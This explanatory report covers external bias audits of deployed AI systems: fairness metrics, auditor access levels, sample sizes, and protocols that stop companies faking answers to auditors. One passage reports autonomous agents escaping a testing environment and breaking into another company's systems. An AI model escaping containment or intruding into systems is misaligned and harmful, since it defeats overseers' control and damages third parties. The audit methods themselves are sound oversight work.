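# External bias audits of deployed AI systems: what they cost, what access auditors get, and how many systems they reach

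## What an external bias audit measures and what the auditor needs

In an external bias audit, people outside the organisation that built or runs an AI system test it systematically to find out whether it treats groups of people unequally. These systems screen job applicants, score borrowers, recognise faces or predict which defendants will reoffend. A system is deployed once an organisation uses it on real people or sells it to customers. Tests of criminal-risk scores and face recognition made these audits well known, and New York City now requires them for some hiring software. How much external audits can do about bias depends on what they cost, what the company lets the auditor see, and how many deployed systems auditors test.

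### Who counts as an outsider

Writers on AI use the word "audit" for many different kinds of evaluation, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it more precisely as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, often against predetermined criteria. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation or an assurance exercise, because the team is not independent.

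Some companies hire the external auditor themselves. A contract then sets the scope of the test, and the auditor depends on the company for the fee. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* lists possible remedies for this conflict of interest, including a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor.

An auditor can also get access on terms the company does not control, as regulators do when they use legal powers of inspection. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers a way to access data and systems that the public cannot see. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) adds that an outsider may gain the authority to examine internal information during a certification programme.

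Journalists, academics and campaign groups often audit systems without the company's consent, and sometimes without telling it. They send the system queries (single inputs submitted to see the output) or run automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. They choose their own targets and have no obligations to the company. But according to *AI auditing* (2024), they typically struggle to get the information needed for a thorough investigation, and after publishing they may face retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

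Papers on AI auditing disagree about what "external" means. Cen and Alur use it for auditors whom the company hires and call the rest "third-party". *AI auditing* nearly reverses this, calling anyone with a contract "internal" and only those without one "external". *Outsider Oversight* (2022) records the same disagreement over paid consultants, whom some people would not count as external because of who pays them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines the term broadly to include audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and official bodies. The broad definition suits the question of how many systems outsiders reach, because it counts both a newspaper's test and a consultancy's.

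### How auditors measure bias

A bias audit compares groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race based on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. Suppose an employer uses software to decide whom to interview. Two hundred men and 150 women apply, and the software selects 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rate is 30% for men (60/200) and 22% for women (33/150).

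The demographic parity gap is the difference between those two rates, here 8 percentage points. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define it as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In symbols:

gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's output for a person with characteristics x, A marks which group the person belongs to, and E is the average. If the output is 1 for "interview" and 0 for "reject", each average is a selection rate. If the output is a probability, the same formula compares average probabilities.

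The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. In the example it is 22/30, or 0.73. The ratio depends on how high the rates are as well as on the gap between them. With rates of 90% and 82%, the gap is still 8 points, but the ratio is 0.91, which looks mild. With rates of 2% and 1%, the gap is only 1 point, but the ratio is 0.50 because one group is half as likely to be selected.

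The best-known threshold for the ratio in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, is one of the bodies that apply the guidelines. Under the rule, federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The example's ratio of 0.73 is below the 0.8 threshold.

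The 0.80 threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The numbers in the example are small enough that selecting three more women, 36 instead of 33, would have raised their rate to 24% and the ratio to exactly 0.80. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.80 can still defend its selection method legally by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the job. But where two methods are about equally valid, the guidelines direct the employer to use the one with less adverse impact.

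The rule's official standing is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal results from a practice, whatever the employer intended) violate the Constitution. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the selection guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims under them. Auditors could also still compute the ratio.

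The measures so far require only each person's group and the system's decision about them. Measuring gaps in error rates also requires the true outcome. A false positive is a person whom the system flags for something that does not happen, and the false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom the system flags. A false negative is the opposite error, such as a capable applicant whom the software rejects.

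The hiring example shows why an auditor cannot find these gaps from decisions alone. Suppose that everyone the software selected could do the job. If 120 of the men and 66 of the women who applied could do it, the software turned away half of the capable applicants of each sex, so the error rates are equal. If instead 90 of the women could do it, the software turned away 57 of them, or 63%, against 50% of the capable men. The software's decisions, the 8-point gap in selection rates and the 0.73 ratio are the same in both cases.

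An audit's conclusion can depend on which measure of bias it uses. COMPAS is a tool that US criminal courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica argued that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met another standard, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to show that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has set the criterion first.

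Both sides in that dispute had outcome data, but Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the true outcome often arrives late or never. An employer seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. This is probably one reason audits of hiring tools rely so heavily on selection rates.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can compute depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels, using terms mostly from software testing and security. The right-hand column below applies each level to the hiring tool.

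| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs, nothing else | Submit one CV twice, under a man's name and a woman's, and compare the results |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Check whether rejected women cluster just below the cut-off score |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, with the ability to retrain it | Calculate which small change to a CV would move the score most |
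| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs or staff | Count the women among the past hires on whose records the developer trained the model |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. There are many levels of access between these two. Casper and colleagues describe one they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. This arrangement is meant to ease a company's fear of leaks.

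Outside-the-box access differs in kind from the other three. Auditors who have only documents and training data cannot query the model, however much material they have. Cen and Alur explain that developers can train many different models from the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness, so the data can suggest a problem without establishing how the finished system behaves. Internal material can, however, reveal design choices. Around 2017, for instance, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Outsiders learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

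An auditor's access tends to depend on its relationship to the company. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either white-box or grey-box access, and independent researchers and civil society groups have black-box access. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough. Casper and colleagues argue that it cannot support a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur defend it as the minimum that every auditor should have.

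### What an audit uses up

An audit needs records or queries, data on protected attributes, computing power, skilled people's time and permission. A shortage of any one can stop it.

Records are decisions that the system has already made about real people, like the 350 applications in the example. Queries are new inputs that the auditor creates. An auditor who writes the CVs can decide which of them carry a woman's name, but one who works from records has to know the sex or race of each real applicant. Many employers never collected this information, and some applicants declined to give it. Under the US selection guidelines, employers must keep records that show the effect of their selection methods by sex, race and ethnic group. The EEOC plans to rescind that requirement too, National Law Review reports, though this part was still only a proposal in July 2026. If the requirement is rescinded,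 auditors may find less of this data in employers' records.

The computing an auditor needs varies greatly. A spreadsheet is enough for the hiring example. Goyal and colleagues study auditors who train a small model, called a probe, to estimate a system's bias from its responses. Their measure of the auditor's computing is the size of this probe.

Skilled time and permission are harder to quantify, but one recent case, a security incident unrelated to bias, illustrates both. In 2026 autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove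 non-public information from their report. Permission usually comes with limits like these on the auditor's questions, time and published findings.

### Why a deployed system is harder to test than a model

Developers usually evaluate one version of a model on a fixed set of examples with known right answers, but few of these conditions still apply after release.

Real job applicants may be quite unlike the examples in the test set, and they adapt. Once they learn that software reads their CVs, some will write for the software. Vadlamani and colleagues describe feedback between people and AI systems that can amplify an existing bias, and uses that nobody planned for. Developers also release new versions rapidly, so a finding about the version an auditor tested in March may not hold for its April replacement.

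Bias can also come from the software around the model. Cen and Alur sketch a hiring system that sorts each CV into a job category, passes it to the algorithm for that category, turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, and applies a cut-off. Any of these steps could introduce bias, and a test of the scoring model alone would miss a fault in the sorting. Many firms build their products on another developer's model, so an auditor of the whole system may need access from both companies, as Diakopoulos notes.

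Finally, people act on the system's output. Suppose recruiters read the rejected applications and add three women to the interview list. The software's impact ratio is still 0.73, but the employer's is now 0.80. Under the US guidelines, enforcement agencies look first at the total selection process and usually don't pursue its separate parts if the total shows no adverse impact. New York's rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole selection process. In this example, the employer meets the four-fifths threshold only if the auditor tests the whole process.

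## How many records and queries a bias estimate needs

In the hiring example, the software selected 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, a gap of 8 percentage points. That gap describes only those 350 people, but an auditor usually wants to know whether the software tends to favour men. Another 350 applicants would have produced a different gap even if the software had not changed, and with groups this small the difference can be large.

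### From a gap to a sample size

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value through chance alone. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ the number of people in each group. One yes-or-no decision has a variance of r(1 − r). Averaging n decisions divides that variance by n, and the variances of two separate groups add up, so the standard error of the gap is

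SE = √[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.22 × 0.78/150), or 4.7 points. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because software with no real gap would produce such a result only 5% of the time. The 8-point gap is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1 point in women's favour to 17 points in men's.

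The impact ratio of 0.73 is just as uncertain, with an interval from about 0.51 to 1.06. For a sample of 200 men and 150 women, software that selected both sexes at the same underlying rate would still give one of them an impact ratio below the four-fifths threshold about one time in five.

None of this shows that the software is unbiased, because the test had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size when it exists. If the true gap is 8 points, an audit of 200 men and 150 women has only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

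Auditors commonly aim for 80%. To get there, the true gap has to exceed the 1.96 cut-off by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. The gap must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. With the same number of people, n, in each group, squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂) ] / (r₁ − r₂)²

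For rates of 30% and 22%, the required sample is about 470 people per group, or 940 in all. At its current size, the employer would need three hiring rounds to collect enough records.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general version of the formula that allows for groups of unequal size and for a gap that the auditor is willing to tolerate. Allowing for a tolerated gap can require a much larger sample. An auditor who must show that the gap is above 3 points, not just above zero, divides by the square of 5 points instead of 8 and needs about 1,200 people per group.

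Auditors who write their own queries can sometimes manage with far fewer. Suppose the auditor submits every CV under both a man's and a woman's name, and the software selects only the man in 9% of the pairs, only the woman in 1%, and treats both alike in the rest. The gap is again 8 points, but pairing removes most of the variation between applicants, so about 115 pairs (230 queries) give 80% power. However, the paired test measures only the effect of the name, so it would miss a gap that arises because the software penalises career breaks, which are more common on real women's CVs.

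### Small gaps and small groups

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a difference between 30% and 26% takes about 1,970 people per group, while detecting one between 30% and 29% takes about 33,000.

Group size is often the bigger obstacle. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 2% of applicants and the software selects 22% of its members, against 30% of everyone else. An auditor who compares equal numbers from the group and the majority needs 470 of each, and finding 470 members of the group takes the records of 23,500 applicants. An auditor who uses all the majority's records will know the majority's rate almost exactly, and so needs only about 216 members of the smaller group. Finding them still takes the records of about 10,800 applicants, or 31 hiring rounds for the employer in the example.

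Singh and colleagues give an example using census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model gave a positive prediction to 44% of white people and 35% of Black people. They calculate that 855 people would be enough to detect this gap, but almost half would have to be Black. Only 7% of the people in the dataset were Black, so an auditor drawing at random would need roughly 6,000 records.

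### Gaps in error rates

Error rates usually require larger samples because the auditor can use only some of the people in each group. To estimate the share of capable applicants whom the software rejects, for example, the auditor can use only the capable applicants. Singh and colleagues account for this in their formula by dividing each group's variance by the share of its members who have the relevant outcome (here, being capable).

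Suppose the software rejects 50% of capable men and 58% of capable women, and that 60% of applicants of each sex are capable. The gap is again 8 points. Detecting it takes about 605 capable people per group, or roughly 1,010 applicants per group, more than twice the 470 needed to compare selection rates. The number is higher partly because only the capable applicants count toward this comparison, and partly because the rejection rates are closer to 50%, where yes-or-no outcomes vary most.

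Auditors need more records when the outcome is rarer. If 5% of borrowers default, an auditor comparing how often a credit score misses defaulters has to collect, on average, 20 borrowers to get one defaulter. In the census example, a gap of 11 points in the true positive rate (the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified) required 1,379 people. A gap of 3 points in the true negative rate (the share of low earners correctly identified) required 6,540.

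### Combined groups

Software can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, and still disadvantage Black women. For example, if 100 people apply from each of four groups and the software selects 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women, the selection rate is 25% for each sex and each race, but 30% for white women and 20% for Black women. An auditor can find this gap only by testing combinations of race and sex, and these groups are small. Adding more characteristics quickly increases the number of groups, and six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes make 36.

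If a group is too small, no result for it can be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections before the auditor can claim that the system disadvantages it. If the system rejects 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The chance that 35 people in a row are rejected at a 90% rejection rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual limit for a false alarm in one direction. The hiring software rejects 73% of applicants, so by the same arithmetic it could reject every member of a group of 11 or fewer without producing a significant result. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity an auditor is trying to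 measure.

Fixed thresholds hide this problem. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits of each of two standard datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of census respondents. They compared their statistical test with a rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For some small combined groups, the rule flagged a violation in roughly half the splits and none in the others, while there was consistently too little evidence under the statistical test. In a large group, the rule did not flag a statistically significant gap because it was below 10 points.

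Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 36 groups and a 5% false-positive rate per test, an auditor should expect about two statistically significant gaps even if the software has no real ones. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 36. At that threshold, detecting the 8-point gap takes about 970 people per group instead of 470.

Even a large dataset can leave few records in each subgroup. For their benchmark, *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 medical prediction tasks, trained models to predict who would have the condition, and compared error rates across 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, and three combinations of them. This divided the test patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, 54 of the 78 had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Because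 the patients are synthetic, the differences in error rates are not evidence about any real hospital, but an auditor who divided a real hospital's records this way would also end up with small subgroups.

Roy and colleagues estimate that detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, but the table behind that number is inconsistent. Its row for 8,000 patients lists a power of 73% for a 5-point gap and also a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points, although a test that could reliably detect 1.6 points would almost never miss 5. The power figure seems to be based only on patients who have the condition, and the minimum gap on all patients. By the formula above, detecting a difference between true positive rates of 30% and 35% takes about 1,375 patients with the condition in each group. That means about 8,000 patients per group if 17% have the condition, the lowest share in the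 benchmark, and about 3,600 if 38% do, the highest. The 8,000 figure is therefore about right for the rarest conditions, but the 1.6-point figure is unsuitable for error rates.

In the benchmark, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 conditions. That result isn't reassuring, because the smallest age group contained only about 30 patients with the condition, and a test with so few patients has 80% power only for gaps of about 33 points or more. These minimums are rough. The gap for disability was 9.5 points, well under its calculated minimum of 17, but it was significant for all 16 conditions, probably because the significance tests pooled three simulated sets of patients.

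### Choosing each query in light of the last

An auditor with black-box access can choose each query based on the answers to earlier ones, instead of drawing people at random. Suppose the auditor knows that the software accepts everyone above some cut-off on a 1,000-point test, but doesn't know the cut-off. A query at 500 rules out half the possibilities, and each later query can halve what remains, so ten queries are enough to find the cut-off. If the auditor also knows how men's and women's scores are distributed, they can then calculate the gap in acceptance rates without another query. Estimating that gap to within 1 percentage point by random sampling would take about 14,700 queries per group, if the acceptance rates are near 30% and 22%.

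*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalised this idea to estimate the demographic parity gap. The auditor starts with a family of models known to contain the company's model, such as all models that add up weighted features and apply a cut-off. Each answer eliminates the models that would have answered differently. The auditor picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, and stops when the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models are at most 2ε apart, where ε is the error the auditor will accept. The midpoint of those two gaps is then within ε of the true gap. Finding the best query is computationally intractable, so the paper also gives a randomised method that needs somewhat more queries but is practical when certain standard learning tools are available.

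They also wanted the estimate to stay accurate if the company later switched to a model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries but different answers elsewhere. They call an estimate "manipulation-proof" if it is within ε of the true gap for every model in the family that agrees with the recorded answers. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, the auditor randomly checks half of the possible profiles in a group and gets an accurate estimate, but the company can then change its decisions on the other half and move the gap by up to 50 points. The manipulation-proof guarantee holds only if the answers during the audit came from the real model and any later model belongs to the same family and still gives the old answers. A company could also fake its answers during the audit.

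Protecting an estimate against manipulation can take far more queries. Yan and Zhang describe a case in which an auditor can estimate the gap to within 25 points from a handful of random queries, but must query more than half of all possible profiles in one group to get a manipulation-proof estimate. With 10,000 possible profiles, that is over 5,000 queries.

How much adaptive querying saves depends on how complex the model might be. To estimate bias to within an error of ε, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the model. For models that weight d features and apply a cut-off, and populations whose features follow bell curves, Yan and Zhang show that the minimum number of queries grows like the smaller of d and 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 features and an error of 1 percentage point, d is 20 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the saving is large.

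For richer families of models, an auditor may need about as many queries as random sampling would take. A family's richness is measured here by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which its models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Yan and Zhang prove that when d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 2.5 percentage points, any auditor limited to a number of queries on the order of the smaller of d and 1/ε² has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing the true bias by more than ε for some population and some model in the family. Once d exceeds 1/ε², no strategy can guarantee an estimate within ε using far fewer queries than random sampling. Large neural networks belong to very rich families, so an auditor of one can't count on needing as few queries as in the cut-off example. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be easier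 to audit.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves bounds for any number of groups, answering a question that Yan and Zhang left open for two groups. In each query, the auditor submits one person from each group and learns only how the decisions compare. The lower bound depends partly on a "star number", the size of the largest set of queries in which, for each query, some model in the family differs from a reference model on that query and agrees with it on the rest of the set. An auditor may have to check the queries in such a set one by one, up to about 1/(2ε) of them, where ε is now the share of comparisons the auditor may get wrong. A second measure of the family's complexity can raise the number of queries needed.

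These bounds apply when an auditor wants to predict the comparisons, which can reveal, for instance, the incomes at which a lender's decisions diverge most. An auditor who wants only the size of the gap can still sample at random, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows each person's group, which many companies' records don't show. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the missing data mainly to legal and privacy concerns, and notes that an external auditor often gets a model's predictions but no personal data.

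The auditor can ask people directly. If 60% answer, the hiring audit has to approach about 780 people per group to get 470 answers. Approaching more people doesn't help if those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose everyone replies except half of the rejected men. The men's apparent selection rate rises from 30% to 46%, and the gap between men and women triples from 8 points to 24.

Auditors can also infer each person's group from their name or address, although New York City does not accept inferred data in the audits it requires. Mistakes in the inference mix the groups, which makes the gap between them look smaller. If the inference is right for 90% of men and 90% of women, and the groups are equally large, the 8-point gap looks like 6.4 points, and the required sample rises from about 470 to about 730 per group. The measured gap shrinks much more when one group is small. Suppose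 200 of 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. A method that is right 90% of the time labels 180 of the 200 correctly, but it wrongly adds 980 people to the group. A true gap of 8 points then looks like a gap of 1.2. If the auditor knows how often the method errs, they can correct the estimate, but they can't recover the lost precision.

An auditor can also combine the company's data with public statistics and calculate the range in which the gap must lie. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts, and the auditor estimates from the census that 90 of the applicants from the first district and 10 from the second belong to a minority. The software selects 10 people from the first district and 50 from the second. The auditor doesn't know which of them belong to the minority, but at most 10 of those selected from each district can. The software therefore selected between 0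 and 20 of the 100 minority applicants and between 40 and 60 of the 100 others, so the gap in selection rates is between 20 and 60 percentage points. The range would be wider if the two groups were spread more evenly across the districts, and it is valid only if the applicants resemble the populations of their districts.

Ramineni and colleagues tested a version of this approach in 25,000 simulated cases. They searched for every combination of the two datasets that fitted the available totals and calculated the gap for each one. The true gap always fell between the smallest and largest of these. The average of the possible gaps was typically off by about 15 points in a single case, nearly twice the gap in the hiring example, but these errors nearly cancelled out across all the cases. Each simulation had only three yes-or-no variables, and computing time grows exponentially with the number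 of variables.

In the EU, part of the difficulty is legal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has loosened this restriction for bias testing. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, EU legislators adopted the package on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July.

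The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, exceptionally process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers may do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must limit re-use of the data, secure it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a gives the same permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators in January 2026, when the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, to keep the "strictly necessary" condition.

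The change probably matters less for external audits than it first appears. It lets companies use such data, but an employer that never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has no ethnicity data to give auditors. It also doesn't mention outside auditors, so a researcher working without the company's agreement gains little from it. A separate proposal on data rules could change more. EU member states agreed their position on it in October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), but it was not yet law.

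### What the formulas leave out

Singh and colleagues advise treating any calculated sample size as approximate. The formulas assume that each record is an independent draw from the population the auditor cares about, but real records rarely are. One person may apply for several jobs, for example. If everyone applies twice and the software's two decisions on a person have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs 50% more applications for the same statistical power. Records collected over three hiring rounds may also come from three versions of the software, in which case the estimate describes an average of the three rather than any single version. Other records will have missing outcomes, or outcomes that the employer defined differently from the developer.

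The formulas also leave out the working hours an audit needs. In the error-rate example, running about 2,020 CVs through the software might take an afternoon, but someone also has to judge which of the applicants could have done the job. If each judgement takes a recruiter 15 minutes, that is about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, before any analysis begins.

The formulas also don't account for a company's refusal to share records, which leaves the auditor with none. A company that chooses which records to share may do more harm than one that refuses, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise without making it more representative.

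## Checking that the answers an auditor receives are genuine and current

A larger sample doesn't help if the company recognises the auditor's queries and answers them differently from those of real users. Guarding against this and checking that the company still uses the model the auditor tested both add to the cost of an audit. An auditor who can inspect the model's internals may find signs of altered answers there, but one with only black-box access needs other methods.

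### Queries with known answers

The simplest check is to include some queries for which the auditor already knows what the system should return. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how likely this is to catch a company that alters its answers:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the company altered, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the company can't tell a check query from the others. Each check query therefore has a qm/n chance of exposing the company, which escapes detection only if all k fail.

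If an audit of 400 queries includes 20 checks that the company can't recognise (n = 400, k = 20, q = 1) and the company alters 40 answers, the auditor has about an 88% chance of catching it. If the company alters only 2, the chance is about 10%. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, each altered answer moves one group's selection rate by half a percentage point, so 2 altered answers can hide a gap that exceeds the permitted limit by 1 point. For an 80% chance of catching a change that small, the auditor would need known answers to more than half of the 400 queries.

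Known answers are also hard to get. Godinot and colleagues suggest asking crowd workers or sending the same query through the company's public service. Crowd workers can judge which answer is right, but the auditor needs to know what the unaltered system would have answered. For example, a model that the researchers trained on COMPAS data was right only about 67% of the time, so about 7 of 20 checks against the true outcomes would have failed even though nobody had altered the model.

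### Hiding which queries count

Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that keeps the company from learning which queries the audit uses. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of possible queries, such as 2,000 CVs.
2. The company runs its system on the whole list and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the table. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
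3. The auditor draws the audit queries from the list at random, say 400 of them, and includes the check queries.
4. For each query, the auditor sends an encrypted request for one position in the table. The company combines the request with the entire table and returns an encrypted result. Because the calculation uses every entry, the company can't tell which answer the auditor wanted. Cryptographers call this private information retrieval.
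5. The auditor decrypts the answers, verifies that they came from the original table, and calculates the gap.

The company can't tailor its answers to the 400 queries or change them once the requests arrive, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 queries. But the protocol doesn't guarantee that the answers in the table are genuine, because the company knows the whole list and could alter answers throughout it.

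Drawing the 400 queries at random from a list of 2,000 does make altering answers riskier for the company. Suppose the auditor allows a gap of 10 points and the true gap is 11. A company that knows the 400 queries needs to alter only two answers to pass. A company that knows only the list needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random 400 may be larger than the gap in the list. By the standard-error formula, with selection rates like those in the hiring example, being 95% sure of passing requires a margin of 6 or 7 points, or about 75 altered answers out of 2,000. With 20 check queries, the chance of detection rises from 10% to about 53%. The paper's theorem uses a far more cautious margin (21 points here), so the number of alterations it gives is sufficient but not the minimum. Lengthening the list alone doesn't improve detection, because the chance of detection depends on the share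 of answers altered.

In simulations of a company that hides half its gap, with q at 0.8 and 50 check queries, the protocol raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, and from 20% to 36% for sex in data on credit-card defaults. For language in a set of hate-speech posts, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was under 1 point and the smaller group made up 8% of the list. The protocol forced the company to remove the whole gap instead of half of it, which doubled the chance of altering any one check query. The benefit would be smaller against a company that already had to hide nearly all of its gap.

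The protocol needs little computing. The company has to run its system on 2,000 CVs instead of 400. A 128 KiB table can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and retrieving one answer from a table that size took 1.1 milliseconds, nearly all on the auditor's side. At that speed, 400 retrievals take less than half a second, after some initial set-up. With an 8 GiB table, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds, mostly on the company's side.

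Agreeing on the list may take more effort, because it has to resemble the company's real applicants. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained a model on Californian census data to predict income, then measured the gap in its predictions between men and women using people from other states. The true gap was 1 point, and although every answer was genuine, the estimates were off by about 13 points on average.

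### Relying on what the auditor already knows

An auditor who can't make the company follow a protocol can still compare the system's answers with their own labelled examples and suspect manipulation if too many answers are wrong. This only requires the company to answer queries. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that the auditor must keep the examples secret, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always produce answers that look both fair and honest.

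Even secret examples offered limited protection in the researchers' tests, which used census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. A company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points because even models with unaltered answers got roughly 10% to 20% of them wrong. The auditor had to tolerate about that many errors, so altered answers could pass as ordinary mistakes. When the researchers raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero for the easiest task, recognising whether a person was smiling, but some of it remained in the other three cases. At the earlier rate of 15 minutes per label, 5,000 labels would take 1,250 hours.

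### Cryptographic proofs

The auditor can get stronger evidence if the company cooperates more. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the company first issues a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights but keeps them secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how the company can then prove what the committed model produces on the agreed inputs without the auditor having to rerun the model.

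The company does most of the computing, and the time it takes depends on the size of the model. For small models that work on tables of data, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that proving one answer took less than a second and checking the proof took 135 to 327 milliseconds. At that speed, the company could prove the 940 answers in the hiring example within about 16 minutes. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 940 answers would take almost ten days.

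FairZK proves an upper limit on the gap instead of proving individual answers. It calculates the limit from the weights and from summary statistics about the population, such as each group's average income. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. But the limit may be well above the real gap, and it holds only if the applicants fit the statistics. *Certified but Private* (2026) calls such limits weaker than those from its own method, which certifies a model's behaviour around individual inputs.

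A proof about the committed model doesn't show that real applicants received that model's decisions. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addresses this by having each applicant's software sign the query and send the auditor a code calculated from the query and the answer. Later, the company proves that the gap across all the answers is below a set limit and that the committed model produced the answers in a random sample. This added little to the applicants' waiting time. The audit took 9.7 seconds per query on average for a model with 42.5 million weights, whereas an earlier method needed about four minutes per query for a network with 130 weights.

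OATH works only if the company builds the protocol into its service and the applicants' software takes part. It also assumes that the company, the applicants and the auditor don't collude, and that every query includes the applicant's protected attribute, which many employers don't record.

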